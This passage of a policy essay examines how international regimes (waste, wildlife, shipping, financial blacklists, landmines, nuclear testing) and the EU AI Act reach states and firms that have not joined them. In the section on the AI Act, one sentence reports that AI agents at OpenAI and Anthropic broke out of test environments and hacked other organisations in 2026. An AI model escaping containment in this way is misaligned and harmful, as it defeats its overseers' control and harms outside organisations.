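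American companies trade hazardous waste under separate agreements. The EPA's *International Agreements on Transboundary Shipments of Hazardous Waste* lists bilateral agreements with countries including Canada, Mexico and Costa Rica, and the January 2021 version also lists Malaysia and the Philippines. The agreements with Costa Rica, Malaysia and the Philippines let those countries send waste to the United States but do not let American firms send waste to them. A wider arrangement among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers hazardous waste shipped for recovery, such as metal recycling, but not for disposal.

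A country without an agreement has to enforce the ban itself. The EPA's *Chapter V*, a collection of its letters, includes one from 1996 about Singapore, a party that had no waste agreement with the United States. A shipment of hazardous waste from Singapore would have broken Singapore's obligations, but American regulations did not prohibit such imports.

The dispute over plastic shows how much freedom Article 11 allows. In 2019 the Basel parties agreed to control much more plastic waste from January 2021. Waste Advantage's *New International Requirements for the Export and Import of Plastic Recyclables* warned American firms that parties could not trade the newly controlled plastic with them without an agreement that met Basel's criteria. In October 2020 the United States and Canada made an arrangement that kept plastic moving between them, so Canada had in effect judged the controls of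 its neighbour and main trading partner. Basel Action Network's *Greens say U.S.-Canada plastic shipping violates treaty* reported activists' objection that Canada, as a party, had to make sure American controls were equivalent to the convention's.

Separate agreements let a large holdout keep much of its trade without joining the treaty, which weakens its reason to ratify. These agreements may not explain why the United States has stayed out, since the legal obstacle that Yang and Fulton describe would exist without them. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, recommended that climate negotiators study the trade clauses in the Montreal, Basel and wildlife treaties as a way to broaden American participation in a new agreement. The Paris Agreement of 2015 contains no such clause.

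### Wildlife permits and ship inspections

CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, requires less of states that have not joined. Its parties issue permits for the species it covers, but Article X allows a party to accept "comparable documentation" from a non-party's authorities if it "substantially conforms" with the convention's requirements. The importing country decides whether to accept the papers for each shipment, and can refuse or seize the goods if the papers are inadequate.

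A permit's reliability depends on the office that issues it, so the parties to CITES have recommended accepting documents from a non-member state only if the CITES secretariat has details of the issuing authority and its scientific advisers. The documents should also certify that the export will not harm the survival of the species. For the most endangered wild species, the parties recommend trading with non-members only in special cases that help conservation or the welfare of the animals.

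Article X of CITES lets a non-member with acceptable papers trade much as a member does, so it gives outsiders little reason to join. Stronger pressure has come from individual governments. In 1986 the United States stopped importing wildlife from Singapore, then a major trading centre outside CITES, and Singapore acceded later that year.

Shipping conventions apply their standards to individual ships, including those from states that have not joined. Parties to MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, apply its requirements to ships from non-party states so that "no more favourable treatment is given to such ships". Conventions on safety at sea and seafarers' working conditions contain similar clauses. The state whose flag a ship flies does not need to consent, because states have authority over ships that choose to enter their ports.

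A ship from a country that has joined a shipping safety agreement normally shows the port inspector a certificate, and the inspector looks further only if there are clear grounds for doubt. A ship from a country outside the agreement has no such certificate, so the inspector examines its equipment, condition and crew more closely. If a ship is unsafe or likely to pollute, the inspector can detain it until the owner fixes the faults. Ports in Europe and the North Atlantic coordinate their inspections and can ban ships after repeated detentions.

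Shipowners dislike delays, so they have reason to prove compliance even when their government has not joined. The United States, for example, has not ratified the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, but the US Coast Guard offers American ships a voluntary inspection and a statement of compliance that owners can show in foreign ports. Port inspection is weakest for ships that rarely visit countries that have joined, and a good result for one ship shows little about how its flag state supervises the rest of its fleet.

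| | Who decides | Evidence | If the outsider fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, Article 4(8) | All parties, at a meeting | National data on each chemical | Trade ban continues |
| Basel, Article 11 | The governments making the agreement | Terms of the agreement and the outsider's waste controls | Parties refuse waste shipments |
| CITES, Article X | Importing country | Permit for each shipment | Customs turns away or seizes the goods |
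| Shipping conventions | Port inspector | Condition of the ship and crew | Ship stays in port until repaired |

The Montreal procedure takes the longest, but it is the hardest for a government friendly to the outsider to influence, because the outsider needs the support of all the parties. Port inspections are quick and rely on direct evidence, but they only work for standards an inspector can check on the spot.

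### Lists that work through banks

The Financial Action Task Force, whose early years Simmons described, has no treaty and cannot give banks orders. But banks treat the countries on its public lists as riskier. In 2000 and 2001 it listed 23 jurisdictions, none of them members at the time. The last left the list in 2006.

Under the current system, assessors from other governments examine a country's laws and results. A country that does badly usually has a year to improve before the task force decides whether to list it. Countries on the "grey list" agree to an action plan, and leave the list once they complete it and assessors confirm the changes during a visit. The task force asks governments to require extra checks on transactions with the few countries on the "black list" and, in the most serious cases, to apply countermeasures. It does not ask for extra checks merely because a country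 is on the grey list, but banks often make them anyway because they fear fines from their own regulators or losing the foreign banks that clear their payments.

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated the effect of grey-listing in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and a machine-learning method chose which economic variables to control for. Grey-listing was associated with an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP. They also estimated falls of 3.0% of GDP in foreign direct investment, 2.9% in portfolio investment (such as purchases of shares and bonds), and 3.6% in other flows (mainly bank loans and deposits). These three figures add up to more than 7.6% because each was estimated separately.

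For a country with a GDP of $100 billion, the main estimate means $7.6 billion less foreign capital coming in. That is a very large effect for a list that carries no formal penalty, and the list may not have caused all of it. The task force does not choose countries at random, and a corruption scandal or political crisis could both lead to a listing and frighten investors. Controlling for economic conditions cannot fully rule this out. Robert Kudrle's *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (2009) examined earlier lists using data on international banking and found no substantial and consistent effect. The two studies cover different lists, periods and countries, so both may be right.

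In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse compared how soon listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime after the task force began a new round of public listing in 2010. Listing significantly increased the chance that a country adopted such a law. Morse also found that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, which supports her explanation that governments responded to market pressure as well as embarrassment. But listed countries started with weaker laws, so they had more room to improve, and the task force also gave them direct advice and deadlines. How much the banks contributed is therefore less certain than the legal change itself.

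The pressure is hard to control. A bank may drop all its customers in a country because checking them costs more than it earns from them, and this can hurt migrants sending money home more than it hurts criminals. In 2024 the Financial Action Task Force changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors, and gave the poorest countries more time.

The task force also has little influence over the largest financial centres. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest rating on the rules for identifying who really owns a company, but the task force did not list the country. Few banks could have stopped dealing with New York if it had.

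### Laws without enforcement

A government can pass a law to get off a list and then do little to apply it. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), the task force judged that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. On company ownership, 52% of the 120 countries assessed had the necessary laws, but only 9% were achieving the intended results.

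In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients followed the international ownership rules, which required them to identify their customers. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,000 emails to such firms around the world, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Firms in tax havens, which had been frequent targets of international pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

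The tax-haven result partly answers the objection, since pressure seems to have changed practice as well as law in some places. It also shows that a country's reputation is a poor guide to what its firms do. Since 2013, assessors have rated results, such as prosecutions and confiscated money, separately from laws. Results are harder to fake than a statute, but they take years to appear, and a country under pressure will want to leave the list sooner. Test purchases like those in the shell-company study are cheaper and could give members evidence within months.

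### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to discriminate between one another's goods or ban imports. They can make exceptions, for example to conserve natural resources or protect health. The opening of Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade forbids them to use these exceptions for "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail".

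The best-known test concerned a 1989 American law that barred shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles in a way comparable to the United States. Shrimp trawlers can drown turtles, and the United States required its own boats to fit their nets with a device that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim for a trade measure, but ruled against the way the United States had applied the law.

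The judges objected to several things that anyone drafting such a measure could avoid. American officials had in practice required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, without asking whether a different one would work as well. They had refused shrimp caught with the right device if it came from an uncertified country. They had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four complainants, and had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt but the Asian countries only about four months. Countries denied certification received no hearing, written reasons or chance to appeal.

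The United States kept the import ban but began to accept programmes "comparable in effectiveness" to its own and offered to negotiate an agreement with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to make a serious effort to negotiate, but did not have to reach an agreement before restricting trade.

By this reasoning, the Montreal exemption makes the ozone ban easier to defend, because an outsider that complies can avoid the ban without joining. The shipping rule is also easy to defend, because inspectors apply the same standard to members and outsiders. A Basel party is more open to challenge if it makes an agreement with one outsider but refuses a similar one to another with equally good controls. These are inferences from the shrimp case. No WTO member appears to have brought a formal dispute against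 the trade clauses of the ozone, waste or wildlife treaties.

Trade law is a weaker check than it was in 2001. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments to it. A government that loses before a first-level panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing. Some WTO members, including the European Union and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not. An outsider that thinks a ban is unfair may therefore have no practical remedy except retaliation. That risk gives the agreement's members a reason to offer outsiders a hearing and a written explanation, even where no court can require it.

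## Relying on a state's own promise

Unilateral adoption rests only on a government's announcement that it will follow a rule, but such an announcement can be legally binding. In 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, French leaders said publicly that these tests would end. The court held that the statements bound France, so there was nothing left to decide. A state can bind itself this way if it speaks publicly and intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return.

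Governments rarely show that they intend a promise to be legally binding. They usually describe their restraint as policy, which a later government can drop. States outside the treaties on landmines and nuclear tests have made promises of this kind since the 1990s, and several of those promises have come under strain since 2024.

### Landmines outside the treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which are designed to be set off by a person rather than a vehicle. The treaty has no standing inspectorate, so the main record of what states do is an annual report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of campaign groups. Its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) acknowledges that this is not a formal inspection system. The researchers rely on public information and stay out of war zones, so they are more likely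 to miss a secret factory than a minefield that injures people.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the 2026 edition, counts 162 parties. The previous edition listed 31 states outside the treaty. Lebanon has since joined and five members have left, so 35 states are now outside it.

Trade in these mines changed the most. The United States stopped exporting them in October 1992, five years before the treaty, and several other non-parties later announced export moratoria. But the United States announced two transfers to Ukraine in November and December 2024, "seemingly reversing" its moratorium, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Iran has also advertised mines for export.

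More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped. Only four of the 40 (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States) were outside the treaty when the 2025 edition appeared, so most of the fall in production came from states that joined. The 2026 edition lists 15 non-parties that produce mines or keep the option to do so, up from 12 a year earlier. Five of them (India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea) appear to be actively producing or developing mines.

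The 2026 edition names Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as non-parties that used anti-personnel mines. Myanmar's army has used them every year since the first edition in 1999, and Russia has laid them across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. It is doubtful that the United States belongs on this list. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes the report's finding that American forces may have dropped antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026, but the treaty does not forbid those mines even for its parties. Most non-parties are not known to be using anti-personnel mines, but most of them are not fighting a war either.

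### American reversals

The United States has changed its policy on using these mines four times since 2014, each time by a decision of the executive branch.

| Date | Policy |
|---|---|
| 2014, Obama | No production or purchase, and no use outside the Korean Peninsula |
| January 2020, Trump | Production and use allowed anywhere, if the mines destroy or deactivate themselves |
| June 2022, Biden | Return to the limits of 2014 |
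| December 2025, Trump | Geographic limits removed again |

The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* describes the 2020 policy as a break with decades of American practice. Vic Mercado, then performing the duties of an assistant secretary of defense, defended the policy by calling mines a vital tool that the military could not responsibly give up. The Pentagon had concluded that the earlier limits left a critical gap in its capabilities. When President Biden restored the limits, American officials announced the change at a meeting of the treaty's parties in Geneva. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*, Germany, Norway, Spain and Switzerland praised the change there. The same administration sent mines to Ukraine two years later, although its policy ruled out such transfers.

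The US secretary of war set the current policy in a memorandum signed on 2 December 2025 (Department of War, 2025). It lets regional commanders authorise mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances and sets no geographic limits in advance. The rules are interim, and the secretary asked for a recommended replacement within 90 days, but none appears to have been published by late November 2026.

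Some limits survived every change. American forces still may not use "persistent" mines, which stay dangerous indefinitely, and any mine they lay must self-destruct within 30 days. No administration has tried to leave an older agreement, the amended mines protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires the United States to record its minefields, take feasible precautions to protect civilians and deal with the mines after fighting ends.

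The 2025 rules on stockpiled mines are less reassuring. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* reports that the 2020 policy told the armed services to keep disposing of persistent mines in inactive stockpiles. The new rules limit disposal to mines that are unsafe or do not work. Any remaining persistent mines that work can therefore stay in storage, and a later administration could allow their use by changing one paragraph.

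### When members leave

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. They were the first countries to withdraw, and all cited the threat from Russia. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from Polish manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

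In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the mine ban treaty while it fought Russia. The treaty does not allow suspension, so Ukraine remains a party and is violating it by making and using mines. The five countries that withdrew, by contrast, followed the legal procedure, which requires six months' notice and does not let a state leave during an armed conflict.

### Nuclear tests without a treaty in force

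The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it would not test unless the United States did. Because the treaty is not in force, it has no parties yet, and nuclear-armed states refrain from testing under moratoria they declared themselves.

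Governments test nuclear weapons far less often than they once did. Between 1945 and 1996 they carried out more than 2,000 tests, or about 40 a year. Since India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea has openly done so, six times between 2006 and 2017.

The American moratorium on nuclear testing began as law when Congress suspended tests in 1992 and barred them after September 1996 unless another country carried one out. India and Pakistan met that condition by testing in 1998, so the United States has since refrained as a matter of policy. American laboratories check their weapons with computer models and "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

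An international organisation in Vienna already runs the monitoring network that the treaty calls for. About nine in ten of its 337 planned stations and laboratories are working. Seismic stations detect vibrations in the ground, while other sensors detect sound waves in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases such as xenon, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. In 2006 the unfinished network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had an explosive yield of less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and a station in Canada later picked up xenon from it.

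The organisation says it can detect explosions anywhere in the world down to about 500 tonnes, roughly a thirtieth of the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and smaller ones in many places. A much smaller test inside a strong container could escape notice, and the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected site until the treaty is in force. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test in June 2020. China denied it, and the network's data could not confirm it. The United States has also accused Russia of very small tests. Because each moratorium is a national promise, states have no agreed procedure for settling such claims.

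On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the United States to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then asked Russian officials for proposals on possible preparations for testing, but maintained that Russia would not test first. By early 2026 neither country had carried out a publicly confirmed explosive test. Both moratoria remained in place, but each government had made its own depend on what the other did.

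### Armed groups that sign

Rebel armies and militias cannot join the Mine Ban Treaty, and they often reject rules that the government they are fighting accepted on behalf of the whole country. The treaty requires each party to punish mine use on its territory, but a government can seldom prosecute fighters in areas it doesn't control, and more than 50 parties have not passed the laws needed to punish it.

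Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation founded in 2000, offers these groups their own document, the Deed of Commitment. A group's leaders sign the deed, which commits the group to a total ban on anti-personnel mines. Geneva Call and the Canton of Geneva's authorities also sign, and the canton keeps the original. The deed states that signing does not change the group's legal status, which makes it easier for governments to tolerate.

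An armed group that signs Geneva Call's pledge promises to give its commanders the necessary orders, train its fighters and discipline those who disobey. It also agrees to report on its progress and to let Geneva Call visit and inspect. Geneva Call may publish what it finds, including breaches. When the Philippine army accused the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a signatory, of laying mines, Geneva Call sent a mission to the southern Philippines in 2009 to investigate. The mission was possible because the group had already agreed to inspection and the government allowed the visit. Governments elsewhere have refused such access because they regard the armed group involved as terrorist.

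Some groups have done more than stop laying mines. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and had destroyed about 20,000 stockpiled mines by 2019. Sudan's main southern rebel movement signed in 2001. Sudan's government ratified the treaty two years later, perhaps partly because the rebels had already given up mines.

Since 1997, at least 70 armed groups have promised to stop using mines, 48 of them through Geneva Call, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Most of the others issued their own declarations. The total is a poor guide to how many groups are keeping a promise today, because groups split, disband or join governments. No group made a new commitment between January 2024 and October 2025, while groups in more than a dozen countries were reported to be using mines.

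A promise made in a peace deal depends on the deal surviving. In 2015 eight armed groups in Myanmar, among them the Karen National Union, signed a ceasefire with the government that included a commitment to stop planting mines. The mine clause appears to have lapsed after the army seized power in 2021. In January 2025 the union's armed wing laid mines on a road, and the mines killed a Buddhist monk. A Geneva Call deed, at least as written, applies regardless of what the enemy does.

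### Norm or lack of need

Campaigners often argue that the mine ban treaty made mines so disreputable that even states outside it avoid them. Another explanation is that those states gave up weapons they no longer needed. American forces, for example, have not used anti-personnel mines widely since the 1991 Gulf War, and a country that does not sell or lay mines gives up little by promising not to. It is rarely possible to prove which explanation is right, but there is better evidence when a state needs mines again. We would expect it to keep its promise if the norm is strong, and to break it if lack of need was the only reason for making it.

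The withdrawals since 2025 favour the second explanation, because the five countries left when they felt threatened. But their generals had not been asking for mines. Finland's armed forces said in 2022 that anti-personnel mines were not a critical capability. The commander of Latvia's forces said in January 2024 that far more efficient weapons were available, and Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country had no current need to leave. Within months, all three governments decided to withdraw. The governments may have wanted to reassure voters or signal resolve to Russia, and the generals may have changed their minds. Either way, politicians decided what the country needed, and expert assessment of the mines' military value was a poor guide to whether the promise would hold.

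Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. This is some evidence that the norm influences states, although Norway's border is much shorter than Finland's and lies in the far north. The American record from 2014 to 2020 is also evidence of this. The United States kept limits during that period that its military later said had left a serious gap, so lack of need cannot fully explain them. The 2025 memorandum still bans persistent mines and defends the new policy partly by its low risk to civilians. The norm seems to have had a more lasting influence on which mines the United States will use than on whether it will use them at all.

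China is the best case to examine for nuclear tests. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests and has a great deal of data for its computer models. China carried out about 45 and has been expanding its arsenal, so it probably has more to learn from new tests. If the American accusation that it tested in 2020 is wrong, China has held back from useful tests for 30 years. But it may have done so because an open Chinese test would free other states to resume testing, rather than because it regards testing as illegitimate. Restraint of this kind can last a long time and then end quickly, because one state's test removes the others' reason to wait.

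### Signs that a promise will last

A legally binding promise gives other states more warning than a policy does. To leave the treaty, the Baltic states, Finland and Poland needed parliamentary approval and then had to give six months' notice, during which the treaty still bound them. The American memorandum of December 2025 took effect immediately. AI companies' voluntary safety policies have the same weakness, because a company can rewrite its own policy. The five countries still left the treaty, so a promise's legal form is better evidence of how it will end than of whether it will last.

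A state's promise is often more convincing if the state has destroyed the means to break it. Finland had destroyed its stock of about one million mines, and although it left the mine-ban treaty in January 2026, it does not expect to begin production until 2028. France dismantled its Pacific test site after its last nuclear test in 1996 and ratified the test-ban treaty two years later, so returning to testing would be slow and visible. But the destruction has to be hard to reverse. In 2018 North Korea announced a testing moratorium and blew up tunnels at its test site in front of foreign journalists, but it did not let in experts to examine the damage. Less than two years later, Kim Jong Un said he no longer felt bound by the moratorium, and in 2022 satellite images showed workers restoring a tunnel.

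Monitoring from a distance helps most when it can detect the breach that the outsider would be tempted to commit. The network run from Vienna would almost certainly detect a full-scale nuclear test, but it is much less reliable for very small ones. No comparable network exists for landmine factories. A government relying on an outsider's promise may therefore need the outsider to open particular sites to inspection, as armed groups do when they sign with Geneva Call.

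A promise is easy to keep when it requires little sacrifice, which probably explains why the American ban on persistent mines has outlasted the limits on where other mines may be used. The military already had mines that destroy themselves, so it lost little by giving up the rest. But a promise that is easy to keep today gives weak assurance if a war, a rival's test or a change of government could make it harder to keep. It is worth asking the outside state what would end its restraint and getting the answer in writing. Russia has at least said publicly that it will test only if the United States does, so other governments know which event to watch for.

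## Reaching firms that have not signed through market rules

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, but not the rules of a market where it wants to sell. The European Union's AI Act binds every developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, wherever the developer has its offices. Meta and the large Chinese developers have not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, but the Act still applies to them. The practical question is how much of the code they end up following anyway.

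### How one market's rules spread

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described cases in which free trade strengthened regulation, though many people had expected companies to move to wherever the rules were loosest. He named this pattern the California effect. American law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than other states. Carmakers built cleaner cars to keep selling there, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national limits along California's lines. German carmakers helped carry the effect to Europe by supporting strict limits there. They already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in America, so they could meet such limits at lower cost than their French and Italian rivals.

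The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the EU's version in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both titled *The Brussels Effect*. She distinguishes a *de facto* effect, in which companies change their products worldwide to meet EU rules, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, since a company already paying to comply may want its local competitors to have to comply too. The de jure effect is likely to last longer, because a company can drop a worldwide policy once a separate European version becomes cheaper but must still obey the laws that other countries have adopted.

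Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect. The market must be too large for companies to give up. The regulator must have the staff, expertise and legal power to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others too. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than something mobile, such as capital. Production must be hard to divide, so that making one version for the whole world costs less than making several.

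Apple's response to two EU laws illustrates the last condition. One law required a common charging port on phones from the end of 2024. Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide in 2023, because making two hardware designs would have been expensive. The other law made Apple allow rival app stores. Apple at first allowed them only in the EU, which it could do because software can check where a user is. Japanese users got them after Japan passed its own law.

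### The conditions applied to frontier AI

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung made an early, detailed attempt to apply Bradford's argument to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They expected both effects for parts of the EU's planned AI law, and thought the de facto effect most likely among large American technology companies whose products the law would class as high-risk. Alex Engler, then at Brookings, was more doubtful that year. He expected a strong effect for AI inside goods such as medical devices, but thought companies could adapt many online services to each country. Both analyses came before ChatGPT and started from a 2021 proposal that had no rules for general-purpose models, so their forecasts don't carry over directly to frontier AI.

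The EU's market size gives it more influence over some developers than others. Companies that sell subscriptions want access to its roughly 450 million mostly prosperous consumers. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2023 that his company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but withdrew the remark within days. A developer that gives its model away has less to lose. When Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but people could still download the model and run it themselves.

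The EU can legally enforce its rules, but it may not have enough expertise to do so. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models and impose fines. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses outside experts. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, acknowledged that evaluating the most advanced models is becoming harder and takes a lot of expertise and time (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

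CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026, finds that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and harms than any American state law. But a strict rule changes little if companies already do what it requires, and the paper also finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirror industry practice.

A developer cannot avoid the Act by moving its laboratory abroad, because the Act applies when the developer offers its model in Europe. The Act is weaker for models that a developer uses only in its own research. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Act exempts some research, but officials could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.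 The outcome of the probes will help show how far market rules apply to work done before a model is sold.

The de jure effect is harder to trace. CSIS finds four duties that recur in American and international frameworks: to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The Brussels effect could explain this, but legislators on both sides of the Atlantic also drew on safety frameworks that leading developers began publishing in 2023, before the EU finished its law. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), by Marco Almada and Anca Radu, argues that countries that copy the Act may import its technical machinery without the protection of fundamental rights that the EU also wants to spread, because the Act is modelled on product-safety law.

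### Splitting, delaying or withholding a model

The fifth condition decides whether people outside Europe benefit. Suppose a developer can meet a rule worldwide at a cost of G, including sales it loses elsewhere because its product is more restricted. It can also meet the rule only in Europe, at a cost of E, and pay S to maintain two versions. Or it can leave Europe and lose profits of R. It will choose the cheapest option, so the rule spreads only if G is lower than both E + S and R. The numbers below are invented.

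| | Rule affects training | Rule affects a filter | Little European business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply worldwide, G | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Comply in Europe, E | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Keep two versions, S | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| E + S | 90 | 45 | 90 |
| Leave Europe, R | 200 | 200 | 30 |
| Result | complies worldwide | complies in Europe only | withholds the model |

Training a frontier model is so expensive that few developers would train a second one for a single market. Siegmann and Anderljung argued that two versions cost more if they have to diverge early in development. Developers add filters and refusals later and can set them by location. EU duties that affect training are therefore more likely to spread beyond the EU than duties that affect only filters and refusals.

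| Duty | Could a developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Respect for copyright in training data | Hardly, because the same data shapes every copy |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Hardly, because one test covers every copy |
| Security against theft of the model | No, a thief could steal it from any server |
| Filters on what users can ask | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | No, anyone can read it online |
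| Documents and incident reports for the AI Office | Yes, other governments need not receive them |

Companies have already tried all three responses: withholding a product, changing it for one region, and changing it everywhere. After Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. When it restored access, it gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training and gave users everywhere a new setting to turn off chat history. Meta's licences for its Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models gave companies based in the EU no rights to the versions that process images, though European consumers could still use products that others had built with those versions.

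Companies often release products country by country, so a product's absence from Europe is weak evidence of a regulatory dispute. RTTNews' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026) reports one such release, of an assistant that carries out tasks for its users. Data protection and competition law also account for several of the best-known delays in the EU. Delaying a release costs a developer less than withholding it entirely, because the developer loses only part of R and gains time to reduce the cost of complying.

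Location is also easier to check than other characteristics, such as citizenship. An internet address gives a rough idea of the country a user is in but does not reveal their citizenship. Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* explains that when the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, Anthropic blocked everybody to be sure of complying. A rule that sorts users by something a developer cannot check may therefore affect all of them.

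Once a developer publishes a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it can separate the EU from other markets only through the model's licence. The Commission would also struggle to enforce a recall, because the developer could take down the file but could not delete copies that others had already downloaded. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company takes on the provider's duties. This closes a gap in the law but may leave a small European firm responsible for a model it did not train.

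### What the AI Act requires, with or without a signature

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and related guidance explain these duties. The Commission expects the training summary by 2 August 2027 for models released before 2 August 2025.

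The Act places further duties on providers of models with *systemic risk*, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. It presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

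The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, which would make its maximum around $6 billion. A foreign laboratory with no office or bank account in the EU might never pay, so the Commission's more useful power against it is to restrict its access to the market.

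The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. A company that signs can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission then focuses on whether the company follows it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The law firm UGGC Avocats describes the benefit as a presumption of compliance, which is a slight overstatement because the Act grants a formal presumption only to companies that follow the EU's harmonised technical standards.

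A company that has not signed the code must show in another way that it complies with the law. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the code and explains how they still satisfy the law. For instance, if the code calls for outside evaluators and a company uses its own staff, it has to explain why their tests are good enough. Companies that have not signed can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The code therefore influences even companies that reject it, because they have to explain how their own practices compare with it.

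Signatories can withdraw at any time. When the code changes, the Commission invites them to sign the new version, so a signature covers only the version signed.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He said it created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted by UGGC Avocats. The complaint about scope has some basis, because the code's safety chapter generally requires third-party evaluations and the Act itself does not, according to CSIS. On the day of Kaplan's announcement, the Commission published guidelines that clarified several of the Act's terms, but Meta had still not signed by October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

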